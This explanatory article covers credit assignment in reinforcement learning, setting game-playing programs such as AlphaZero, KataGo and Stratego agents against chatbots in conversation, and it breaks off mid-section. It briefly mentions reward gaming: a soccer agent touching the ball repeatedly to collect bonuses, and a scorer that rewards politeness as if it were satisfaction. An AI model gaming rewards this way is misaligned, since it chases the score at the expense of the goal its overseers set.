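# Credit assignment in conversations with people and in board games

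## What is the credit assignment problem?

Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each action contributed to a later result. It is a central problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical scores (rewards) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The task is difficult because a score can arrive long after the actions that led to it. A chess program may make forty moves and then receive a single score for losing the game. A language model may handle a complaint over a dozen messages and receive only a score reflecting that the customer cancelled. It is impossible to tell from that score alone whether one early message decided the outcome or nothing the model wrote made any difference.

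Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated the problem with chess and checkers. These games end in a clear win or loss, but each result depends on "a vast number of internal decisions", and a learning program needs some way to divide the credit among them. The simplest scheme is to divide it equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each gets a millionth. Minsky wrote that this works when the decisions are nearly independent of one another, but that systems built that way are weak problem-solvers. The paper also quotes Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" carries enough information for a program to learn anything in a reasonable time, and wanted to break the game into subgoals and reward those. This doubt proved too strong, at least for board games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, later outplayed every human with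 the game's result as its only score.

Credit assignment involves two problems. Temporal credit assignment means working out which moment mattered, such as the ninth move of a game or the thirtieth. The structural problem is to identify which parts of the system were responsible for a move. A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and some contributed more to the ninth move than others. *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1984), a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, addresses the temporal problem.

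Minsky describes an early program by Friedberg that failed at structural credit assignment. It generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer and, after each success, made the individual instructions in the successful program more likely to appear again in the same places. It learned to solve some trivial problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that an instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together.

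Neural networks now have a good general method for the structural problem, backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the network's output. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on learning from feedback, describes backpropagation as a theoretically sound way to turn global feedback into local feedback. The temporal problem, which is the one long conversations make hard, has no equally settled solution.

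### The basic terms

An *episode* is one complete run of an activity, such as a game of chess or a conversation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a chatbot's episodes vary a good deal in length, depending on both the chatbot's decisions and the user's replies. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply.

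The *return* is the total reward collected over an episode. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor to favor earlier success. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If the only reward is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and there is no discounting, the return is the result of the game.

*Value* is the return that a policy can expect from a given situation onward. If a program wins 60 of every 100 games from some position and loses the rest, the position has a value of 0.6 for that program. The value would be higher for a stronger program, which would win more often from the same position. One way to estimate value is with *rollouts*, each of which is one sampled continuation from a given point to the end of the episode. In a board game, the policy plays on from a position until the game ends, and we record the result. A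 rollout of a conversation might start at the customer's fourth message and run until somebody says goodbye. The average return over many rollouts approaches the value.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better its expected result is than the policy's average result in the same situation. Suppose a customer has demanded a refund, and the system is equally likely to ask what went wrong or quote the returns policy. If asking settles the complaint 70% of the time and quoting settles it 30% of the time, the situation has a value of 0.5, the average of the two, and the actions have advantages of +0.2 and −0.2. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

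The last two terms are *state* and *observation*. The state is everything that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of it that the system sees. In Murphy's example, a robot in a maze sees a door, but many doors in the maze look alike, and the right move depends on which one this is. In chess the state and the observation are the same, because the whole position is visible. In a conversation the system sees the words but not the other person's mood, aims or private decisions. Researchers model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes in response to each action and produces an observation at each step. The policy has to use the history of observations, because the latest one may be ambiguous. Ideally the system would keep a probability for every possible hidden state and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after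 each observation. In practice everyone approximates this calculation, because doing it exactly is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable".

This list of definitions omits credit because researchers agree on what it means in words but disagree on how to quantify it, as Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) found in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate this with a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines whether the reward arrives. After a good first action, every later action has an expected return of 1, so ranking actions by expected return would put these later actions level with the first, even though they have no effect. Advantage does better here because it gives the later actions zero. But once the policy always takes the right first action, that action also has zero advantage, since it is no better than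 what the policy already does. Advantage is therefore a poor measure of an action's merit, but it is useful for training because it shows which way the policy can still improve.

### How credit changes the policy

A large family of training methods, called policy gradient methods, uses credit in the following way. After an action *a* in a situation *s*, the training program updates the parameters θ by

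θ ← θ + η · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action under the policy. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to change the parameters to make this action more probable in this situation. The logarithm makes the change larger for rare actions, which keeps common actions from becoming more probable merely because they are chosen more often. A positive advantage A(s, a) makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with larger magnitudes producing larger changes. The learning rate η is a small constant that limits the effect of any one experience. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the product of advantage and direction, averaged over the situations and actions that occur under the policy, is proportional to the gradient of the expected return, so many such updates together increase the return.

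Backpropagation computes the ∇ factor, which assigns structural credit. The advantage assigns temporal credit, but the formula doesn't specify how to estimate it. If a mistake gets a positive advantage estimate, the update makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

### Two ways to estimate credit

The *Monte Carlo* method waits for the end of the episode and uses the final result for every action in it. *Temporal-difference* learning uses the change in predicted value from one step to the next. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains the contrast with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A temporal-difference method immediately uses Tuesday's better-informed forecast to raise the forecast for days like Monday. A Monte Carlo method waits until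 Saturday, then corrects the whole week's forecasts against the actual weather. Temporal-difference learning goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and so could learn at every move.

Suppose a program wins a game in four moves. Its chance of winning starts at 0.5, then goes to 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 1 after successive moves. The second move was a blunder, since it lowered the chance from 0.8 to 0.3.

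| Move | Chance before | Chance after | Temporal-difference credit | Monte Carlo credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The Monte Carlo column is the result, 1, minus the chance at the start, 0.5, and it is the same for every move, blunder included. The temporal-difference credits single the blunder out, and they sum to 0.5. That is no accident. When one adds up successive changes, each intermediate number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends survive:

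(0.8 − 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.8) + (0.4 − 0.3) + (1 − 0.4) = 1 − 0.5

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Sutton uses the general form, in which the final result minus any prediction equals the sum of the changes in prediction after it.

The same identity explains why the Monte Carlo method is hard to fix. An obvious refinement is to subtract the chance just before each move instead of the chance at the start, which gives +0.5, +0.2, +0.7 and +0.6. The blunder still gets positive credit, because its +0.2 adds the +0.1 and +0.6 of the next two moves, which reflect the program's later luck or skill, to its own −0.5.

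Averaging over many games removes the leak. The program wins three games in ten from the position after the blunder, so over ten such games the blunder's plain Monte Carlo credit is +0.5 three times and −0.5 seven times, an average of −0.2. The program's average move from the position before the blunder gets +0.3, because it wins 80% of those games. The difference is 0.5, which equals the drop in win probability from 80% to 30% that the blunder caused. *The Credit Assignment Problem* makes the same point, that one can associate a reward with every action that came before it and good actions will still come out on top in expectation, but with much more noise.

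In this example, measuring the blunder's average credit with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 games with the same position and move. For a subtler mistake, one might want a standard error of 0.01, which takes about 2,100 games. A neural network can help by pooling experience from similar positions, but according to the essay, the noise cancels only if the learner gets into the same situation repeatedly. Still, Monte Carlo credit has the great advantage of needing no value estimates. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training method for language models that compares the final scores of several attempts at the same task, relies on this kind of credit.

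Temporal-difference credit is less noisy because it leaves out everything after the next prediction, but it still includes the other side's reply. The +0.6 on the last move may therefore come more from an opponent's error than from the program's own play. The credit equals the advantage only when averaged over many such replies.

Sutton gives an example of the method's advantage. Suppose long experience has shown that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there to the known bad position, and wins anyway. The new position looks like a winning one if judged by the final result, but a bad one if judged by the position that came next. If the 90% figure is right, the second judgment is the better one to draw from a single game.

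Sutton also tested the two approaches on a random walk along a row of five positions, with an exit at either end and an equal chance of a step left or right. The learner had to predict, from each position, the chance of leaving by the right-hand exit. Sutton used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went over the same ten walks until its predictions settled, the pure temporal-difference method had the lowest error and the final-result method the highest. When it went through each walk only once, a blend of the two did best. The pure method learned more slowly there because the outcome of a walk directly corrects only the prediction just before it, and each step further back takes another pass. This is a toy problem in which the learner can always see the current position, so the results support the principle but don't show how much the method would help elsewhere.

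The weak point of this method is its value estimates. Suppose the second move in the table was actually a sound sacrifice, and the true chances were 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1. The move deserves a credit of 0, but a program that misjudges the next two positions as 0.3 and 0.4 gives it −0.5, and gives the last move +0.6 instead of +0.1. The credits still sum to 0.5 because the intermediate values cancel whether or not they are right, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual credits are correct. Playing more games does not average this error away unless the value estimates also improve.

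The cancellation also helps when designers add bonuses for progress because the final reward is too rare. These bonuses can backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly rather than try to win. If the bonus is instead the change in some fixed score of the situation, moving back and forth earns nothing. Without discounting, the total reward over an episode, including bonuses, then differs from the original return only by a constant, so the best policy stays the best even if the score is bad. This protects a learner that adds up all the later bonuses when it judges an action, but any error in the score can mislead one that counts only the action's own bonus.

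Sutton describes another case in which a temporal-difference method fails. The bad position usually leads to defeat, but it always leads to victory when the new position came before it. The method will still lower its estimate of the new position, even though that position never leads to defeat. The bad position is really two different states that look the same, so a single value is wrong for both. Sutton calls this case odd, and in chess it is, because the position is all there is to know. It is common in conversation, where a customer who says "Fine, thanks" may be satisfied or may have given up, and an estimate based on those two words is the same either way.

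## How does AlphaZero work out which moves won the game?

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) presented AlphaZero as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go. AlphaZero starts from random play, knowing nothing about chess except the rules, and its only reward is the result of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It uses these results to learn how good positions are, rather than to reward or punish the moves that led to them. It finds better moves by searching through the alternatives in each position.

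### The network and the search

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is the policy, which gives a probability for each legal move. The second, v, is a single number that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. If that player would win 60 games in 100 from a position and lose the other 40, the position has a value of 0.2.

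Before each move of a training game, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and tries out a line of moves. It stops when it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, whereas older programs of this kind played every simulation to the end of the game. The network evaluates the new position, and the program then updates two numbers for each move that led to it: N, the number of simulations that have taken the move, and Q, the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

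Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for choosing moves inside a simulation. In a position *s*, the program takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the network's probability for the move, ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high P and that the search has seldom tried. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus and slightly raises the bonuses of the others. Early simulations therefore follow the network's probabilities, while later ones depend increasingly on the evaluations. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so a move gets a high Q only if it remains strong against good replies.

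Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 800 simulations, the search has visited them 100, 600 and 100 times. Every simulation takes the move with the highest total, so the three totals end up almost equal, and the differences between the moves' average evaluations can be estimated from the visit counts. With c = 1, the final bonuses are about 0.14 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.06 for C. B's average evaluation must then be about 0.13 higher than A's and 0.04 higher than C's, which means that A has the lowest average evaluation even though the network gave it the highest probability.

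AlphaZero divides the visit counts by their total to get a new set of probabilities, π, which here are 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. It uses these to choose its move and as the target for the network's next round of training.

### What the network learns from a game

AlphaZero plays both sides of its training games, so its opponent is always as strong as it is. This matters because a game's result is informative only if it was uncertain beforehand. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster gets the same score whichever moves they play, so they can't learn from the scores which moves were better.

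When a game ends, the program stores its positions, each with its search probabilities π and the result z from the viewpoint of the player to move. If White won, the positions with White to move carry +1 and those with Black to move carry −1. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the legal moves. The first two terms assign the credit. The last term is regularisation, a small penalty on large parameters that makes the network less likely to memorise its training data.

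The term (z − v)² fits the value output to the results. A single result is a noisy estimate of a position's value, but the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average result. For the position with 60 wins and 40 losses, predicting 0.2 gives an average error of 0.96, while predicting a certain win gives 1.6. Learning values from final results is the Monte Carlo method, and AlphaZero needs a huge number of games to average out the noise.

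Successive positions from one game add little to this average because they are similar and share one result. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run that used no more than about 30 positions per game on average, since using all of them might have led to overfitting. The paper also reports how closely human chess concepts predicted the value output during training. Early on, the value output depended mostly on material, the balance of pieces on the board. King safety and mobility became important only much later. This order is plausible for a learner that has only game results to learn from, since an extra queen decides far more games between weak players than an exposed king does.

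The term −Σ π(a) log p(a) pulls the move probabilities toward the search probabilities and does not include the result z. Suppose AlphaZero played move A in the example, which it would do one time in eight when drawing from π, and then won. The table compares AlphaZero's update with a policy gradient update that uses the win, +1, as the credit for the move.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | New target | Push from the search | Push from the win alone |
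|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (played) | 0.5 | 100 | 0.125 | −0.375 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 600 | 0.75 | +0.45 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 100 | 0.125 | −0.075 | −0.2 |

The last two columns show how much each method changes the raw scores from which the network calculates its probabilities, before multiplying by the learning rate. For the search, this change is the target minus the current probability. Rewarding the win would make the inferior move A more common and the best move, B, less common. The search lowers A's score even though AlphaZero won, and would have raised B's score just as much if AlphaZero had played B and lost. It also gives a target for all three moves, including the two that AlphaZero didn't play.

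Results still affect the policy, but indirectly. They train the value output, which supplies the evaluations in later searches. Those evaluations determine the visit counts, which train the move probabilities. One game's result can therefore change how AlphaZero plays in similar positions in other games, but it doesn't directly reinforce or discourage the moves played in that game.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's procedure as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The program evaluates its current policy by playing games with the search and recording the winners, and it uses the search to find a better policy. The network then learns to match the improved policy, which makes the next search stronger.

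This works only if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone, and in Go it chose much better ones. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the network winning a game. Even after millions of games of imitating the search, the network still had much to learn from it.

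### Where the search can go wrong

The search depends on the network's evaluations, so errors in them can mislead it, just as errors in value estimates can mislead temporal-difference credit. Averaging gives the search some protection. Silver and colleagues note that Q combines the evaluations of many positions, so errors that differ between positions tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs instead use the evaluation at the end of the line with best play by both sides, so a single large error can reach the top of the search. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the positions share. If the network overrates a whole type of position, the search will keep steering toward it until enough lost games have corrected the value output.

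Exploration is another weakness, because a move the search hardly visits gets hardly any credit, however good it is. AlphaZero mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that every legal move has some chance of a visit, but this is not always enough. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, found in informal tests that a good move could receive a poor first evaluation and then no further visits. Wu's program, KataGo, forces the search to visit such moves a minimum number of times. Unless a move turns out to be good, KataGo then subtracts its extra visits before computing the training targets, so the network doesn't learn to imitate the exploration.

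### What it costs to learn from results alone

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, using a batch of 4,096 positions at each step. In chess this took about nine hours and 44 million games, or about 1,400 games per second. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the later version of the work by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that 5,000 of Google's neural-network processors generated the games, while only 16 processors of a newer generation trained the network.

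AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours and 300,000 steps of training, or roughly 19 million games if it played at a steady rate. The fully trained program then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. The paper also reports similar performance in all of its independent training runs, so the result did not depend on one lucky start.

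In the training run that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero played 20% of its games to the end whatever the position. In the other 80%, it resigned if its expected score fell to 5% or less. AlphaGo Zero used a similar rule and played out 10% of its games to check it. DeepMind set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games the program could have won. Resigning saves time, but it replaces the true result with the program's own prediction, so a few games are labeled wrongly. Playing some games to the end limits these errors.

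AlphaZero needs many games mainly because of its value output. Each search yields a detailed target for the move probabilities, but the value output gets, as Wu puts it, "only one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo addresses this by running a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a much faster one on the rest, so the same computing power produces more games. At the start of the main run, a full search had 600 simulations and a fast one 100. The network learns only from positions that received a full search.

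KataGo also gets more information from each game. A game of Go ends with each player owning some of the points on the board, and the player with more points wins, after an adjustment for moving second. KataGo's network learns to predict the owner of every point and the final score as well as the winner. If a player lost because of a misjudged fight in one corner, the result alone doesn't identify which part of the board was responsible, but the network's ownership predictions will have large errors in that corner. This divides the credit by place rather than by move, but it helps the network learn from fewer games. In Wu's comparison runs, it still helped when the program was close to the strength of human professionals.

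KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about one fiftieth of the computation (1.4 years on a single graphics processor, compared with 74). The ownership targets account for only part of this reduction. Wu also changed the network's design and added some inputs specific to Go, which both helped. Still, the comparison shows that much of AlphaZero's computation was avoidable, and that learning only from a win or loss uses just part of the information available at the end of a game.

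### Learning without search

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a forerunner of AlphaZero, a backgammon program that learned from final results without using search to produce its training targets. TD-Gammon's network estimated the expected outcome of a position. The program scored every legal move with this network and played the best one for whichever side was to move. After each move, the training program corrected the estimates by temporal-difference learning, using the real result for the last correction. A parameter called λ controlled how far back each correction reached, from the latest position only (λ = 0) to every earlier position in full (λ = 1).

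At first, the reward came after a very long delay. Normal backgammon games last 50 to 60 moves, but random players often took several hundred or even several thousand. Even so, a version of TD-Gammon given only the raw position reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It was about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on games by human experts. Later versions added Neurogammon's handcrafted descriptions of the position, more training and a shallow search during play. One of them lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

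Part of TD-Gammon's success probably came from self-play and from backgammon itself, rather than from temporal-difference learning, its method of assigning credit, because a simpler method also did well. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair started with a network whose parameters were all zero and improved it by hill-climbing, making small random changes and keeping those that did better in play. This method assigns no credit to individual moves, since it judges only the network as a whole. It still produced a competitive player, although not one with TD-Gammon's record against champions.

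### Learning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out what position follows each move. Two years after AlphaZero, DeepMind introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero replaces the rules inside the search with a network that learns to predict the consequences of moves. The network converts the position into a list of numbers, then updates the list for each move that the search tries. From the updated numbers it predicts the probabilities for the next move, the value and any immediate reward. The numbers don't have to describe a real board, as long as those predictions are accurate.

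MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, MuZero played about as well searching with its learned model as with the true rules, even when each search had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. A program can therefore compare moves by search without having the rules built into that search.

MuZero kept several of AlphaZero's advantages. Its training games followed the real rules and ended in exact results, and it could play as many of them as it needed. It was given the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions it imagined while searching. It also ran 800 simulations per move. The method does not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

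In the same paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much search contributes to learning, as opposed to playing strength. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action without search. They kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They suggest that search provides a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are noisy and biased. MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, too few to try each of the eight possible actions, and it learned faster with more. These results support search as a source of credit, but they come from one game in which points arrive throughout play, so they don't show how much search would help when the only reward comes at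 the end.

A sparse and delayed reward does not by itself make credit assignment hard. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that the problem had remained extremely difficult when rewards were delayed, and that reinforcement learning had had few large practical successes. But TD-Gammon learned even though its earliest rewards came after hundreds or thousands of random moves, and AlphaZero learned chess from one number per game. Sparse and delayed rewards do make learning take more computation, as KataGo's more efficient training shows, but these programs could still learn because they could always play another game and get an exact result at the end.

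## What do board games provide that conversations with people lack?

AlphaZero could learn from one result per game because board games have several features that make credit easier to assign. Researchers doubted early on that its methods would work without them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos was unsure that AlphaZero's ideas would transfer easily, because "Games are a very, very unusual thing." Noam Brown, who built poker programs, objected that most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, pointed out that all the successes had come in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. The article also contrasted the simple goal of a game with that of a self-driving car, which must be prompt, legal and safe at once.

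These doubts concern different features, and some activities have one without another. In two-player poker, neither player sees the other's cards. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once on a map of Europe. Customer service is closer to everyday conversation, but some of its tasks have results that can be checked. If the system has to change a flight, a program can compare the final booking database with the correct one, as the benchmark τ-bench does.

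| | Go | Two-player poker | Stratego | Diplomacy | Service task with a checkable database | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible state | Yes | No | No | Board only | Records only | No |
| Exact restarts and simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Board only | Database only | No |
| Undisputed result | Yes | Yes, but noisy | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the booking | Rarely |
| Result on one scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the booking only | No |
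| A copy can replace the other side | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cheap, unlimited episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without the talking | Only with a simulated customer | No |
| Short list of legal moves | Yes | Yes, apart from bet sizes | Yes, after the set-up | No | No | No |

### A visible state

In Go, the value of a position depends only on the board and on how the two sides play from there, while in poker it also depends on how they played before. Suppose the pot holds two chips and a player bets one more. The opponent has a middling hand that beats a bluff and loses to anything else. Calling the bet therefore wins three chips against a bluff and loses one otherwise. If one in ten of this player's bets is a bluff, calling loses 0.6 chips on average. If half of them are, it gains one chip. The opponent sees the same cards and the same bet in both cases, but the value of calling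 changes with how often the player would have bet with a weak hand. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why choosing a move is harder with hidden information: the move's value depends on what the players did, and would have done in other circumstances, up to that point.

In games with hidden information, a value network that sees only the public record has no well-defined value to learn, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) points out that AlphaZero's kind of search is not sound in these games. It introduces a poker program, ReBeL, that gets around the problem by expanding the state to include a probability for every hand that each player might hold. This is practical in Texas hold'em,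 which has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, too many to list.

Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, samples arrangements instead. It first learned by playing against itself, raising the probability of decisions that led to wins. A second network then learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. In a match, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network, tries each candidate move in them, plays on for up to 40 moves and averages the evaluations of the positions it reaches. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), needed about thirty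 times as many games to reach the level of human experts.

The Stratego program Ataraxos did not search during training, and neither did a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Generals.io program with an ordinary policy gradient method and rewards based only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Both programs learned only from the moves with the largest estimated advantages. This halved the computation per training step in Generals.io and made training faster and more effective in Stratego. Apparently, most moves in a long game matter so little that a learner can ignore them.

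So hidden information alone does not prevent a system from learning from final results. But these games hide the state only from the players. The training program has a record of where every piece stands, so it can correct each of the second network's guesses. There is no such record of a customer's mood. A system can ask the customer, but it then has to interpret the reply as well.

Hidden state also makes it hard to tell mistakes from bad luck. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, separates decision errors, where the system had the information and chose badly, from information gaps, where it could not have known better. Most current methods score both by the outcome, so they penalize a sensible reply to a customer who had already decided to leave.

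### Restarting from the same point

AlphaZero compares moves by returning to the same position hundreds of times. Ataraxos can do this with hidden information as well, because its simulator can restart from the middle of a game with every piece in place. In a conversation, a system sends one message, sees one response, and can't go back to try another message on the same person in the same frame of mind.

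Zhang's survey contains two propositions that make the cost of this exact. The proposition about restoring the state describes what a restart makes possible. Restore the situation just before an action, take the action, and continue to the end. Then restore the same situation, take a different action, and continue by the same rules. The average difference between the two results is an unbiased estimate of

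Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′) | same state before the action]

where R(a) is the result after the action and R(a′) the result after the alternative. Luck may differ between the two branches, which adds noise but no bias. The answer does depend on the alternative and on the policy that plays on afterward. A chess move can be excellent compared with a random move and poor compared with the best one, so a claim about an action's effect has to state the comparison.

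The proposition about text records shows what can happen when a conversation can't be restarted. Suppose a tutor's pupils all type the same words, although half of them are upset and half are calm. The tutor, who can see their faces, comforts the upset pupils and pushes the calm ones, and all of them succeed. The log records only the words, the tutor's choice and the result, so it shows that half the pupils were comforted, half were pushed, and all succeeded. At least two different worlds could have produced this log.

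| | Upset pupil, comforted (in the log) | Upset pupil, pushed | Calm pupil, comforted | Calm pupil, pushed (in the log) | Average effect of comforting rather than pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | +1/2 |
| World B | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | −1/2 |

In world A, comforting works for every pupil, while pushing works only for calm ones. Comforting all the pupils would give a success rate of 1 and pushing them all would give 1/2, so the average effect of comforting is +1/2. In world B, pushing works for every pupil and comforting makes calm ones fail, so the effect is −1/2. Because the worlds differ only in cases that never occur, a million more conversations with this tutor would look the same in both, and no method could determine from the log whether comforting is better or worse than pushing.

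Recording the pupils' moods would not be enough to fix this, because the tutor never pushes an upset pupil. The tutor would also have to try both approaches on both kinds of pupil. If the tutor sometimes chose an approach by tossing a coin, a researcher could compare the results of those choices and estimate the average effect of pushing without knowing anyone's mood.

This example is extreme, and it applies most directly to logs of people, who act on things that the text leaves out. A chatbot that sees only the text can't tell which pupils are upset if all the pupils type the same words. If it draws its replies at random from its policy, it is in effect tossing the coin. The comparison then works as long as the chatbot tries both replies often enough after the same text. But apart from the opening, a long conversation almost never repeats an earlier one word for word, so a learning algorithm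 has to pool similar conversations, and the pupils in them may differ in ways that matter.

Commercial systems often remove the randomness too. In Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Riezler (2019) notes that companies avoid exploration because it means showing customers worse outputs. A translation service shows each user its single best translation, and the user at most rates that one. Riezler cites proofs that learning from logs without exploration is impossible in general. Variety in the users' requests sometimes makes up for the missing exploration, but the learner can't control that variety.

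### A result that nobody disputes

A poker player knows how many chips each hand won or lost, but much of that is luck. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) report in *AIVAT* that matches between people and programs had gone on for days without a statistically significant winner, even when the margin was large. Their method, AIVAT, removes some of the luck. Suppose the next card raises a player's estimated winnings by 40 chips compared with the average over all the cards that could have come. AIVAT subtracts 40 chips from that player's result. Because the chances of each card are known, these corrections average zero, so the corrected result stays unbiased even if the estimates of winnings are poor. AIVAT also corrects in a similar way for the choices of any player whose strategy is known. It can reach a firm conclusion with less than a tenth as many hands.

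*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) adds that AIVAT becomes less effective as fewer players' strategies are known. It would have almost nothing to use in a conversation, because nobody knows the customer's strategy or the odds that this customer was having a bad day.

The recorded result of an open conversation may be wrong. Suppose a scorer confuses success and failure in a random 20% of conversations. A reply that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points will then seem to raise it by only 6, and if about half of the conversations succeed, detecting the effect equally well will take about 2.8 times as many conversations. More data can make up for random errors like these, but not for consistent ones. If a scorer mistakes politeness for satisfaction, polite replies will keep getting too much credit however many conversations there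 are.

Human judgments can still be useful despite these errors. Riezler describes an experiment in which people rated 800 machine translations on a five-point scale. A reward model trained on those ratings improved the translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The raters agreed more when scoring translations than when choosing the better of two, partly because the researchers could correct for raters who were generally harsh or generous. Translation is an easier case than conversation, though, because the raters could see the whole product.

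Checking a database removes doubt about part of a conversation's result. If the customer wanted a Tuesday flight and the database now shows one, the booking succeeded. The database doesn't show whether the customer will use the company again.

### A result on one scale

In Go, only winning matters. Diplomacy's scoring is less obvious, but players still know it in advance. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 wins. If the game ends in a draw, one common rule divides the score in proportion to the square of the number of centers each player holds, so ten centers earn four times as much as five.

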